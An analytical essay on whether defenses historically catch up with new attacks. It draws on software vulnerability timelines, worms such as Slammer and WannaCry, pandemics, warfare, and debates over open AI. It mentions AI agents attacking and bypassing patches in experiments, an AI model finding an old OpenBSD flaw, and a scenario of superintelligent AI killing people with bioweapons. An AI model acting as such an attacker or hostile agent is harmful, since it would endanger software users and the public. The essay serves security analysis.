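# Do defenders keep pace when attackers move first? The historical evidence

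## What does it mean for defense to keep pace with attack?

In *How Changing Technology Affects Security*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2012) describes how a bank robber at the end of the horse-and-buggy era could flee in a motorcar while the town's police still had none. Cars were on sale, but the town had to agree that it needed one, find the money, choose a model and train its officers. Londoners under attack from German V-2 rockets in 1944 had no effective defense to buy. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), an early study of nuclear strategy, rated the defenses against the V-2 at practically zero.

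In both cases attack ran ahead of defense. Military scholars have long asked how far ahead attack can get and for how long, and researchers in computer security and public health have taken up the question more recently. Many people answer it with the rule of thumb that every dangerous capability sooner or later meets a matching defense. We can check this rule against three historical records: software flaws and their fixes, pandemics and the vaccines and drugs against them, and surprise in war. To do that, we need to define "sooner or later" and "matching" more precisely.

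### The terms

A *countermeasure* is anything that stops an attack or sharply reduces its harm, such as a software patch, a vaccine, a device or a tactic. How large the reduction must be depends on how much harm a single successful attack does. The British used fighters, antiaircraft guns and balloons against the V-1, the slower flying bomb that came before the V-2. Towards the end of the main eighty days of attack, they were bringing down about three quarters of the bombs. Some 2,300 still hit London over the eighty days, but the city kept working. On the best day, August 28, 1944, only four of the 101 bombs that approached England reached London. Brodie and colleagues remark that survivors would not have considered this a good record if those four had been atomic bombs.

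The *first-mover lead* is the period in which an attacker can use a capability that defenders cannot yet counter. Schneier has called a very similar idea a "security gap". In Infosecurity Magazine's *Black Hat 2012* (2012), he attributes the gap to attackers making the first move and having a shorter procurement cycle.

The *defense lag* is the time from when an attack could first be used to when a countermeasure is widely deployed. It usually lasts longer than the lead, because one defender's remedy does little to protect the others. Schneier notes that if only one town bought a police car, the robber could move to another town.

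A lag counted from the first possible use of an attack can be long without causing a large loss. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had been there for 27 years. By this definition the lag was about 27 years, but the flaw did harm only if somebody else had found and used it earlier.

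Defenders sometimes learn of a capability before attackers have it, and the time in between is their *head start*. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls it an "adaptation buffer". She writes about AI, where the strongest models are expensive to build and only a few companies have them at first, but the cost of reproducing any given level of ability then falls quickly. In the meantime, defenders can see what is coming. Toner suggests gaining time by slowing the capability's spread a little and forecasting it earlier, but concedes that the buffer may prove too short or the necessary changes too hard. The *exposure* is the work of building and deploying a defense that remains when the head start ends.

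A defender also has a *reserve*, the loss it can absorb and still recover. The reserve may consist of territory, spare forces, backups or hospital capacity. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction when it divides a society's resilience into the abilities to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps a society resist a biological attack, and a vaccine stockpile helps it recover. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider term, "societal adaptation", for anything that reduces the expected harm once an AI capability has spread to a given extent, including both countermeasures and reserves.

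Society may have withstood past attacks more because it could absorb the damage than because its defenses caught up quickly. Schneier (2013), in *Our Security Models Will Never Work*, argues that attackers generally benefit from new technology first, but society still wins, mostly because attackers cannot do enough damage to destroy it. He doubts this will last, because a single attacker can do more damage as technology advances.

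The *survivable lag* is the longest defense lag after which the defender can still recover. It depends on the reserve and on how fast the attack depletes it.

### Four stages of a defense lag

Before a lag can end, defenders have to notice the attack, devise an answer, produce it and deploy it. Suppose criminals learn to shut down a water company's pumps by radio. The company takes 10 days to notice, 20 to devise a new controller, 10 to have enough made and 160 to send technicians to every pump, or 200 days in all. An AI system that did the first three steps ten times as fast would save 36 days, while doubling the number of technicians would save 80.

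With 60 days' warning, the company no longer has to notice the threat, so 190 days of work remain and the exposure is 130 days. If the company can truck in water for 90 days before people have to leave for good, its survivable lag is 90 days. People would then have to leave if the criminals struck as soon as they could. The AI system cuts the exposure to 103 days, which is still too long. The extra technicians cut it to 50 days, which is short enough for people to stay.

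The slowest stage varies from case to case. For the police it was deployment, for the V-2 it was devising any defense, and for the OpenBSD flaw it was noticing the problem. Speeding up the other stages does not remove the causes of delay at the slowest one. Finding software flaws faster, for example, does not increase the capacity to repair them. According to *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), that capacity depends on staff, tools, testing, vendors' release cycles and the constraints of running a business.

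The slowest stage of defense adds the most time to the response to a single attack, but when attacks keep coming, it also limits the rate at which defenders can handle them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models software flaws as a queue in which attackers multiply around each flaw until defenders have discovered and patched it. In one version of the model, defenders keep pace only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they patch them. In a numerical example where AI speeds up both sides, patching gets faster, discovery becomes the bottleneck, and the number of exploits, which had been finite, grows without limit. This result comes from a model and nobody has measured it in a real network, but it challenges the assumption that little changes if AI helps attackers and defenders equally.

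The stages can also start over. In an experiment reported in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing the same software. The defender submitted code changes in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials. In one of the rounds the attacker won, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original attack, but the attacker then read the patch and found another way in. A patch bypassed this way is hardly a countermeasure in the sense used here, and a record that gives only its release date will make the lag look shorter than it was.

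### Cost and timing

Strategists usually compare attack and defense by cost. The *offense-defense balance* is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes an example from the earlier literature in which a state needs $3 million of forces to defeat a neighbor that has spent $1 million on its defense, so the balance is 3:1. The paper sets aside the advantage of striking first as a separate matter.

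Their model of software flaws makes it easy to see what drops out. A program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them and a defender finds D, each at random, and the attacker can use only the ones that the defender has missed. As long as neither has found them all, the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard for them. If each side finds 20, the attacker can expect to have 16 usable flaws. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. Growing effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker first and the defender later. The defender's advantage can still come too late, and the model can't show whether it does. It has only a single round, as Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge, so it doesn't show how many years the two sides spend near the middle, where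 the attacker does best, or what the defender loses in those years.

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expected a similar pattern from AI. They thought that defenders would gain more than attackers in the long term, that attackers might gain more at first, and that the "transitional period may be tumultuous" either way. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, published the same month, Schneier argued that defenders have the advantage at first, because an AI system can find a flaw in order to fix it more easily than it can find one and turn it into a working attack. He expected that advantage to shrink.

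An experiment can remove the lag entirely. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents against each other in contests where each side attacked the other's machines while keeping its own running. Both sides had the same targets and worked at the same time. In these contests, attackers had no inevitable advantage. This is decent evidence about the relative difficulty of attack and defense, but not about how a hospital that installs patches slowly would fare. The paper calls for further trials with realistic delays.

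The V-2 was the opposite case, in which Britain had no countermeasure but was ahead on cost. The missile "baffled the defense", as Brodie (1946) wrote in *Implications for Military Policy*, but it was so expensive and inaccurate that it probably did less economic damage than it cost Germany.

A favorable balance also does not help a defender who does not invest in defense. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls this conclusion trivial, and perhaps it is. But results about the balance tend to assume that companies invest in their defense, and that assumption needs to be checked company by company.

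### Three versions of the belief

People who say that defense catches up may mean any of three things, and different evidence would refute each.

1. A defense always becomes possible. The evidence against this would be a threat that still has no countermeasure after long and serious effort. Strictly, even that would not refute it, because the answer might turn up next year. The claim needs a deadline before anyone can check it, and a few decades seems generous.
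2. A defense always arrives, meaning that somebody builds it and most of those at risk get it. A remedy that was known and workable, but that most people at risk never received while the threat lasted, would refute this.
3. A defense always arrives before the loss is irrecoverable. One defender who went under while the countermeasure was still on its way would be enough.

The claims get stronger down the list, and it is easy to move from the weakest to the strongest without noticing. President Truman avoided this mistake. He expected a defense against any new weapon but did not trust it to come in time. In October 1945 he told Congress that "Every new weapon will eventually bring some counter-defense against it" (Truman Library, 1945). In the same speech he warned that the United States could never again count on having time to arm after an attack, and asked for a year of military training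 for all young men.

Survival alone is poor evidence for the third claim. London survived the V-2 without a defense against it because the city had enough in reserve to absorb the rockets that fell. Each case therefore needs separate findings on whether the defender recovered and whether a countermeasure contributed to the recovery.

The answer also depends on whose losses we count. A city may recover from an attack that killed some of its residents, and a conquered state can lose everything in a war that its allies go on to win. I take the defender to be the organization, population or state under attack, because if each person counted as a defender, a single death would disprove the third claim.

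If pressed, most people would say that defense usually keeps pace with attack, not that it always does. A single counterexample wouldn't refute that, so testing the claim requires counting cases.

### What the three records can measure

Only software has enough cases for statistics. Public databases list many thousands of flaws, with dates for their disclosure, often for the patch, and sometimes for the first known attack. These dates can be used to estimate the typical intervals between these events and how they have changed. The attack dates are the least reliable, because a careful attacker leaves no evidence of when an attack happened. Because most victims of software attacks recover, the record mainly shows whether defenses arrive and how fast, and provides much less evidence about irrecoverable loss.

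There have been too few pandemics for statistical analysis, but nobody plans a natural one. The virus mutates, but nobody times the outbreak for a week when hospitals are short of staff or designs the virus to evade a vaccine. The time from the first cases to wide vaccination is therefore a fairly clean measure of how fast defenders can work, and there are counts or estimates of the deaths in the meantime. An engineered pathogen, released at a time and place somebody chose, could be worse than this record suggests.

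In war, the opponent chooses when to attack and then adapts. After the First World War, the British believed that depth charges and Asdic, an early form of sonar, were the complete answer to the submarine. Brodie and colleagues point out that in the Second, an only slightly improved U-boat sank more than 23 million gross tons of shipping. Dating "the" countermeasure can therefore be badly misleading, because the threat it countered has changed. Wars are also hard to compare, and the long-run data on conflict deaths show losses but not how long defenders took to respond. But states have fallen within weeks of a surprise attack, and of the three records, the military one shows most directly whether a defense came before the loss was irrecoverable.

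## Why do many people expect defenders to catch up?

Much of the recent argument about whether defense catches up comes from a dispute over openly released AI models, which anyone can download and run, including criminals. In January 2024, a TIME reporter asked Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, why he was sure these models would not help attackers more than defenders. LeCun said he wanted to open the technology up as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". If somebody built a malicious AI system, he said, smarter and better ones would take it down, as police and armies do with violent people. The reporter objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would not have in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons too.

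Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a more specific reason in a 2024 letter on open-source AI. Governments and large companies have far more computing power than most criminals. He argued that if everyone has access to "similar generations of models", those with more computing power can hold the rest in check. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, objected in TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". The argument also applies only to work that computing power can speed up. A government can use its data centers to find a flaw in hospital software before criminals do, but the hospitals still have to install the fix.

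In August 2026 Zuckerberg extended the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he called for distributing it widely instead of centralizing it. According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, he asked readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win cases regardless of merit, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He thought that giving everyone defensive tools would likewise make every computer system more secure. In a passage that appears in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he also wrote that each transformative advance in history brought fears that people would be left behind, and that each time more people ended up prosperous, healthy and free. That may be true of the long run, but it leaves out how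 long people waited and who lost out in the meantime. Zuckerberg himself does not rely on wide access to stop biological threats, for which he wants governments and other institutions to coordinate how advanced models come into use, according to Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*.

LeCun is also confident partly because he thinks the danger is small to begin with. In 2024 he cited a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which had found that the AI models of the time did not make it easier to plan a biological attack, though he acknowledged that future systems were "a different story". In 2026, after leaving Meta, he told a United Nations event that people had "very widely overstated" the dangers of AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons, and he compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press. *On the importance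 of Open Source AI* has a transcript of the 2026 speech. By then Claude Mythos Preview had found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, so the danger was no longer hypothetical, at least for software.

### Favoring defense on purpose

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is also optimistic about defense, but he does not expect it to win by itself. He thinks people should deliberately speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, a program he calls "defensive acceleration." He argues that new technology has often repaired the damage done by older technology, but only because people set out to make that happen. For example, the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

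*My response to AI 2027* (2025) is Buterin's reply to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. He suggests that better air filtering and ventilation might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, tests that immediately told infected people to quarantine by another factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system of the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together these measures would reduce transmission 18-fold. Scientists commonly estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so with these measures each case would lead to at most one more, and the outbreak would stall or die out.

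The three factors are Buterin's guesses, and multiplying them assumes that nearly every building has the filters and nearly every person has the tests. He agrees that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world. But he argues that the scenario's economy, which can cover fields with robot-built factories by 2030, could also install lamps and filters. That is a fair reply to the scenario, though it helps less against an attack that comes before such an economy exists.

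Buterin expects the "endgame" in software to strongly favor defense. If only an attacker has a superhuman tool for finding flaws, the attacker will find many. If everyone has one, developers will run it on their code before release and leave little for attackers to find. The outcome depends on nobody getting far ahead. Like LeCun, Buterin wants AI to spread widely for this reason, but he doesn't want it to advance as fast as possible. He thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, because people would have more time to prepare.

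### War deaths since 1400

In 2023 the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok found little evidence that new technology had greatly shifted the balance between attack and defense. From 1400 to 2013, the share of the world's population killed in war each year varied widely but showed almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when soldiers fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, and biological attacks have not become noticeably more frequent or damaging.

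Tabarrok tentatively suggests that attackers and defenders are mostly the same people, using the same technology. An invader has to defend the territory it conquers, and a hacker needs secure computers too. A technology that makes invasion easier helps every state attack but also makes every state harder to defend, so the balance of power may not change much. States also find it hard to keep a new weapon secret, so whoever invents one can expect to face it before long and has good reason to work on a defense. Tabarrok grants that AI could be different, or that we may be near some threshold, but he thinks anyone who claims this bears a heavy burden of proof.

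War deaths, however, are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defense. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns favored the defender, yet the death rate reached one of its highest peaks because neither side could break through or was willing to give up. An attacker with an overwhelming advantage can end a war in weeks with few dead. The death rate may depend mainly on how many people a state will sacrifice before it surrenders. Territory is arguably a better guide, and control of it has become far more concentrated, in large part through conquest. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30 percent of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago must have held far less than 1 percent.

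The graph of war deaths also has a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step upward means ten times as many deaths. The line ranges roughly between 1 and 100 deaths a year per 100,000 people. For a world population of 8 billion, that is the difference between 80,000 and 8 million deaths a year. A death rate that keeps returning to its average can still swing too widely to be called stable, and a state that fell during a peak did not benefit from the later return to normal. It is harder to tell whether the peaks have risen, because a few wars account for most of the deaths, and one or two more such wars could look like a trend when there is none.

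In computing, losses are a misleading measure of the balance between attackers and defenders, because people decide how much to put at risk. During the Second World War, governments assembled teams of brilliant people to break one another's ciphers, and often succeeded. By the 2010s, anyone could download free encryption software that, as far as outsiders knew, no government could break directly. The balance had moved a long way toward the defender. Losses did not fall to nothing, because people responded by moving their shopping, banking and business online. If codebreakers had kept their advantage, people would have put much less online, and losses might have been just as modest. The shift counts against Tabarrok's claim that the balance hardly moves, but its direction supports his optimism.

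The record on biological attacks provides less evidence. Sequencing reads DNA, which helps defenders identify outbreaks, but someone building a pathogen needs to write DNA. Most of the price drop would also have made no difference to a small group of terrorists, because sequencing still cost far more than they could afford. It had been affordable for such a group for perhaps eight years when Tabarrok wrote, and eight years without an attack is weak evidence about an attack that might happen once in fifty years.

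His explanation works best for states of similar strength. It assumes that attackers have something to lose from their own weapon, and that a rival has time to copy it. A group willing to die in the epidemic it starts doesn't need a vaccine, and an AI system that no longer depended on human labor would not need breathable air. If the first state to get a new weapon conquers its neighbor within a month, the neighbor has no time to copy it.

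Finally, there is *survivorship bias*, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to leave evidence. The defenders who did worst are the most likely to be missing from the record. If an invader wiped out a people, they left no later census, and if they also had no writing and no literate neighbors, their destruction may be missing from the statistics altogether.

### Why attackers may gain first

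Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a mechanism by which defense eventually wins, which gives optimists a better argument than a trend would. Under the same mechanism, attackers may do better at first. Their model of an invasion shows this most clearly.

Suppose that a border has ten sectors and that each side can fit at most ten brigades into a sector. To break through a sector, the attacker needs more than two brigades for each defending brigade, and it loses two for each one it destroys. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker fills as many sectors as it can. Garfinkel and Dafoe prove that neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. The following result assumes that both armies grow at the same pace.

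| Brigades on each side | Defending brigades per sector | Sectors attacked | Brigades that break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 40 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

While the defensive line is thin, a larger army lets the attacker break through in more places. As the line thickens, each breakthrough takes more brigades, but the attacker can't fit more than ten into a sector. At 50 brigades a side, the attacker can't break through anywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940, as a real example. France had not extended them along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

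In their model of software flaws, too, the attacker does best partway, when each side has found half of them. The defender's costs follow an awkward pattern. Take a program with ten flaws and an attacker who wants to end up with one that the defender has missed. If the defender has found D of the ten, the attacker must expect to find

10 / (10 − D)

flaws to get one it can use. That is about 1.1 if the defender has found one flaw, 2 if the defender has found five and all 10 if the defender has found nine. A defender who goes from one flaw to five does five times the work and does not even double the attacker's. Going from five to nine takes less than twice the work and makes the attacker's job five times as hard. Most of the benefit comes at the end, so a company that stops halfway has paid for a defense without getting much of one.

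This result depends on the model's assumptions that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the next flaw is as easy to find as the last. The first assumption may understate defenders' chances. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and if they found exactly the same ones, an attacker who worked no harder than the defender would have none left to use. The second assumption overstates defenders' chances, because programmers constantly write new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to win clearly only if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws, and find them faster than programmers create new ones. Buterin himself predicts that, outside the parts that matter most for security, companies will use better tools to write more code instead of safer code. The third assumption matters less, because Garfinkel and Dafoe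 report that the basic pattern holds even when flaws get harder to find. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, even if nobody has patched it yet.

The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of attack. It holds only if a defender who spends enough can cover every point well enough to stop an attack there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defense. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. Ten missiles lead to two hits on average, and a hundred missiles lead to twenty. Growth on both sides therefore helps the attacker at every scale. The ship could prevent this only by surrounding itself with a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Drones that hover and coordinate their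 movements might be able to form such a wall, though Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

### Is there only one balance?

Both Tabarrok's evidence and the slogan that AI "favors defense" rest on the assumption that there is a single balance between attack and defense. The Course Correct, an essay series on attack and defense in AI and biotechnology, starts by rejecting this assumption. It argues that the balance depends on who is attacking, what they want to achieve, and who is defending, and it uses three invented countries to show how much the balance can vary.

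Suppose Countryland, which is flat, wants to seize half of Nationplace, which is mountainous, and has to spend three times as much on the attack as Nationplace spends on defense, a balance of 3:1. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, Nationplace has to spread its small population more thinly, and the balance may drop to 1:1. Nationplace could seize half of Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would have to spend to stop it, a balance of 1:6. Countryland is at a disadvantage in both roles, but a smaller one when it attacks. Multiplying the two balances for seizing half the other country gives 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2. A result below one means that each country does relatively better by attacking than by defending, so strong defenses in one country are not enough to remove the temptation to strike first.

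Defenses can also make things worse. In the essay's example, Countryland builds impenetrable walls along its borders and becomes much safer from Nationplace. A third country, Stateground, has a secret stockpile of contagious biological weapons that it has never used because it fears the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear. The story is contrived, but a worldwide average of war deaths would not show this kind of change between two opponents until the attack came. The essay doesn't reject defensive technology, but it credits diplomacy and alliances more than invention for peace.

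### Could some technology have no affordable defense?

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an argument that, if correct, means the general record of attack and defense offers little reassurance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued invention will eventually produce such technologies, and that they will very probably devastate civilization unless it becomes much better at policing individuals and governing itself globally.

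Bostrom's best-known illustration is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from everyday materials. Real nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but physicists did not choose that obstacle and could not have known beforehand that it would exist. With millions of possible bomb-makers, even a physically possible defense could fail because it cost too much to install in every city.

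Buterin objects to having a dominant power watch everyone, a remedy that people often attach to the hypothesis. A powerful AI could take over such a system and turn it against the people it was supposed to protect. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". That may well be the better policy where affordable defenses exist, but the hypothesis concerns cases where they don't.

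History cannot settle the matter, because people can only look back on it if their civilization survived. Suppose people have invented 30 dangerous technologies, and each had a 10 percent chance of being a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it. The chance of surviving all 30 is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 percent. An observer on another planet who had picked one civilization in advance and then saw it survive could reasonably conclude that the risk was probably lower than 10 percent. But in the 4 percent of cases where a civilization survived, its own people would always see 30 technologies that had not destroyed them, exactly as they would if there were no black balls. Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own survival, so a clean record is not worthless, but it does not amount to 30 successful tests.

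The problem is much smaller for disasters that leave witnesses. If new technologies often came close to ending civilization, the historical record should also include many disasters that killed a tenth of a continent's people, and survivors can count those. They can also count the companies, populations and states that collapsed before a defense arrived, as long as somebody nearby kept records.

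## How long do defenders have before a software flaw is exploited?

A flaw in Flash Player, Adobe's program for showing animations in web browsers, shows the stages in the life of a software flaw.

| Stage | Date for the Flash flaw | Who could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers introduce the flaw | Unknown | Nobody, because nobody knows of it |
| Attackers discover it | By September 3, 2017 | One group, against any user |
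| Adobe discloses it | February 1, 2018 | More groups, against any user |
| Adobe releases a patch | February 6, 2018 | Many groups, against users without the patch |
| Users install the patch | From February 6, 2018 | Fewer targets remain each day |

*Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) reports that APT37, a North Korean espionage group, was the first to exploit the flaw. The Russian group APT28 was using it within eight days of the disclosure, and criminals and a second North Korean group were using it within about a month.

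*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers used before a patch was publicly available. If the first attack comes after the patch, security researchers call the flaw an *n-day*. The Flash flaw was a zero-day, but most of the groups that used it started around the time of the patch or later.

The gap between disclosure and patch is usually short. Metrick and colleagues found that it averaged about nine days among 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019, and that 59 percent of the flaws were disclosed and patched on the same day. Software makers often arrange this by asking whoever found the flaw to keep quiet until the patch is ready. Lidestri and Rowe, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, found that patches in a national database came before disclosure about as often as after it. Most of the defense lag therefore comes before disclosure,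 while defenders don't know about the flaw, or after the patch, while they haven't installed it.

### Time-to-exploit

*Time-to-exploit* is the number of days from the release of a patch to the first observed attack. It is negative if the attack came first, so for the Flash flaw it is −156. Metrick and colleagues measured it this way for Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. Mandiant has since reported a steep fall in the mean.

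| Period | Mean time-to-exploit, in days |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

The first three values appear in SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* and the last two in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. Kutscher (2026) infers this in *M-Trends 2026* from the latest figure, but that figure is a mean, which can't show how often it happens. If attackers first exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before the patch, the mean would be −7 days, even though the patch came first in nine cases out of ten.

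The share of zero-days is better evidence, and it has changed much less. In 2018 and 2019, when the mean was 63 days, about 58 percent of the flaws that Metrick and colleagues studied were already zero-days, so attackers exploited most of them before a patch was available. In 2023 the share was 70 percent (97 of 138 flaws), according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The number of zero-days has not risen sharply either. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

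The mean seems to have fallen partly because very late attacks disappeared. In 2019, Mandiant first saw attackers use a flaw that had been patched about nine years earlier. A single delay of that length, roughly 3,300 days, raises the mean of a sample of 60 by 55 days. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, at least a quarter of the flaws in earlier years went unused for more than six months after disclosure, but only two of the n-days from 2023 did.

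Some of those late attacks may be missing only because of how Mandiant chose its samples. The 60 flaws in the 2018–2019 sample included older ones that attackers first exploited in those years. The 138 flaws in the 2023 sample were all new that year, and Mandiant published its results in October 2024, so the analysis could not have included a flaw that attackers first exploited three years after its patch.

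The dates of first attacks are also uncertain. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for 393 days on average, but companies commonly delete their logs after 90 days. By the time such a company notices the intruders, it can no longer find out when or how they got in. The true first attacks probably came earlier than the recorded ones in every period. But defenders have become better at detecting early attacks, which may make the trend look steeper than it was.

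Rapid7, another security company, measures time-to-exploit differently, counting the days from a flaw's publication to its entry in a US government catalog of flaws that attackers are known to use. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) reports that Rapid7's mean also fell, from 61.0 days to 28.5. The two companies' latest means are more than a month apart, so neither is very informative without its definition. But both fell, and attackers are probably getting faster.

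These figures cover only the small fraction of flaws known to have been attacked, so a mean of −7 days does not imply that attackers have probably already used a flaw disclosed this morning.

### Installing the patch

The telecommunications company Verizon measures how fast organizations install patches in its yearly report on data breaches. According to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), the security company Qualys supplied more than a billion anonymized records for the report over four editions. The records cover flaws in the same government catalog that Rapid7 used, so they are the ones organizations have most reason to patch quickly.

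CyberScoop quotes results for more than 13,000 organizations. In 2025 they took a median of 43 days to fully patch one of these flaws, up from 32 the year before, and they fully patched only 26 percent of the flaws, down from 38 percent. The median presumably covers only the flaws that were fully patched, since a 43-day median for all of them would mean that at least half were patched within that time.

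The median number of cataloged flaws that an organization had to patch also rose, from 11 to 16, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Both 38 percent of 11 and 26 percent of 16 are about four. Applying an overall percentage to the median organization is crude, but the result suggests that organizations fixed about as many flaws as before and fell behind because there were more of them. That would fit the earlier point that finding flaws faster doesn't add capacity to repair them.

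Attackers need less time. They first exploited 12 percent of the n-days from 2023 within a day, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month, CPO Magazine reports. Mandiant's 7 days and Verizon's 43 can't be added to give attackers a window of 50 days, because one figure is a mean and the other a median, and they describe different sets of flaws.

Older data in Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2026) track attackers and defenders over about 15 months. Attackers had the advantage for about nine of those months and defenders for six. When an exploit (a working attack program) was released before the patch, attackers had the advantage for 12 of the 15 months. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?*, which draws on 473 flaws disclosed in 2019 and exploited by attackers, puts the average advantage from such an early release at 47 days. Most of the attacks came slowly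 enough for a quick defender to benefit, since attackers took about two and a half months to reach half of the organizations they would eventually reach.

Verizon says that AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Mandiant is more cautious, attributing the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025 to human and systemic failures. These statistics end before AI systems began finding flaws in large numbers in 2026.

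### Two worms that came after the patch

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. The SQL Slammer worm struck Microsoft's database software on January 25, 2003, six months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. The worm fit into one small packet of data, which each infected computer sent to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed.

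Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the number of infected computers at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected computer would become 75,000 after about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes. Slammer actually took about ten minutes to infect 90 percent of the vulnerable computers, at least 75,000 in all, partly because it clogged the networks it was spreading through. Ten minutes was still too little time for anyone to install a patch.

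The Slammer worm stopped Bank of America's customers from withdrawing money from most of its cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights. Many victims didn't know they were at risk, because other companies had built Microsoft's database into their own products. But defenders were lucky that Slammer did not delete or steal anything, that a restart removed it from a computer's memory, and that network operators could block the one kind of message it sent.

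The WannaCry worm struck on May 12, 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used to spread, which was in the way Windows computers share files. The worm encrypted its victims' data and demanded a ransom. Former officials told the Washington Post that the US National Security Agency had used the flaw for years. An unknown group published the agency's attack tool four weeks before the worm appeared. If someone had recorded the agency's first use, the time-to-exploit would be negative by several years, yet most of the known damage came after the patch.

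The WannaCry worm reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and estimates of worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS*, by Britain's National Audit Office (2017), found that the worm had disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. The health service canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government later put the cost at £92 million. The service's IT agency had told hospitals in March and again in April to install the patch.

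Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, unintentionally stopped most of the worm's spread on the first day. He found an unregistered web address in the worm's code and registered it to track infections. The worm tried to contact this address before spreading and shut down if it received a response.

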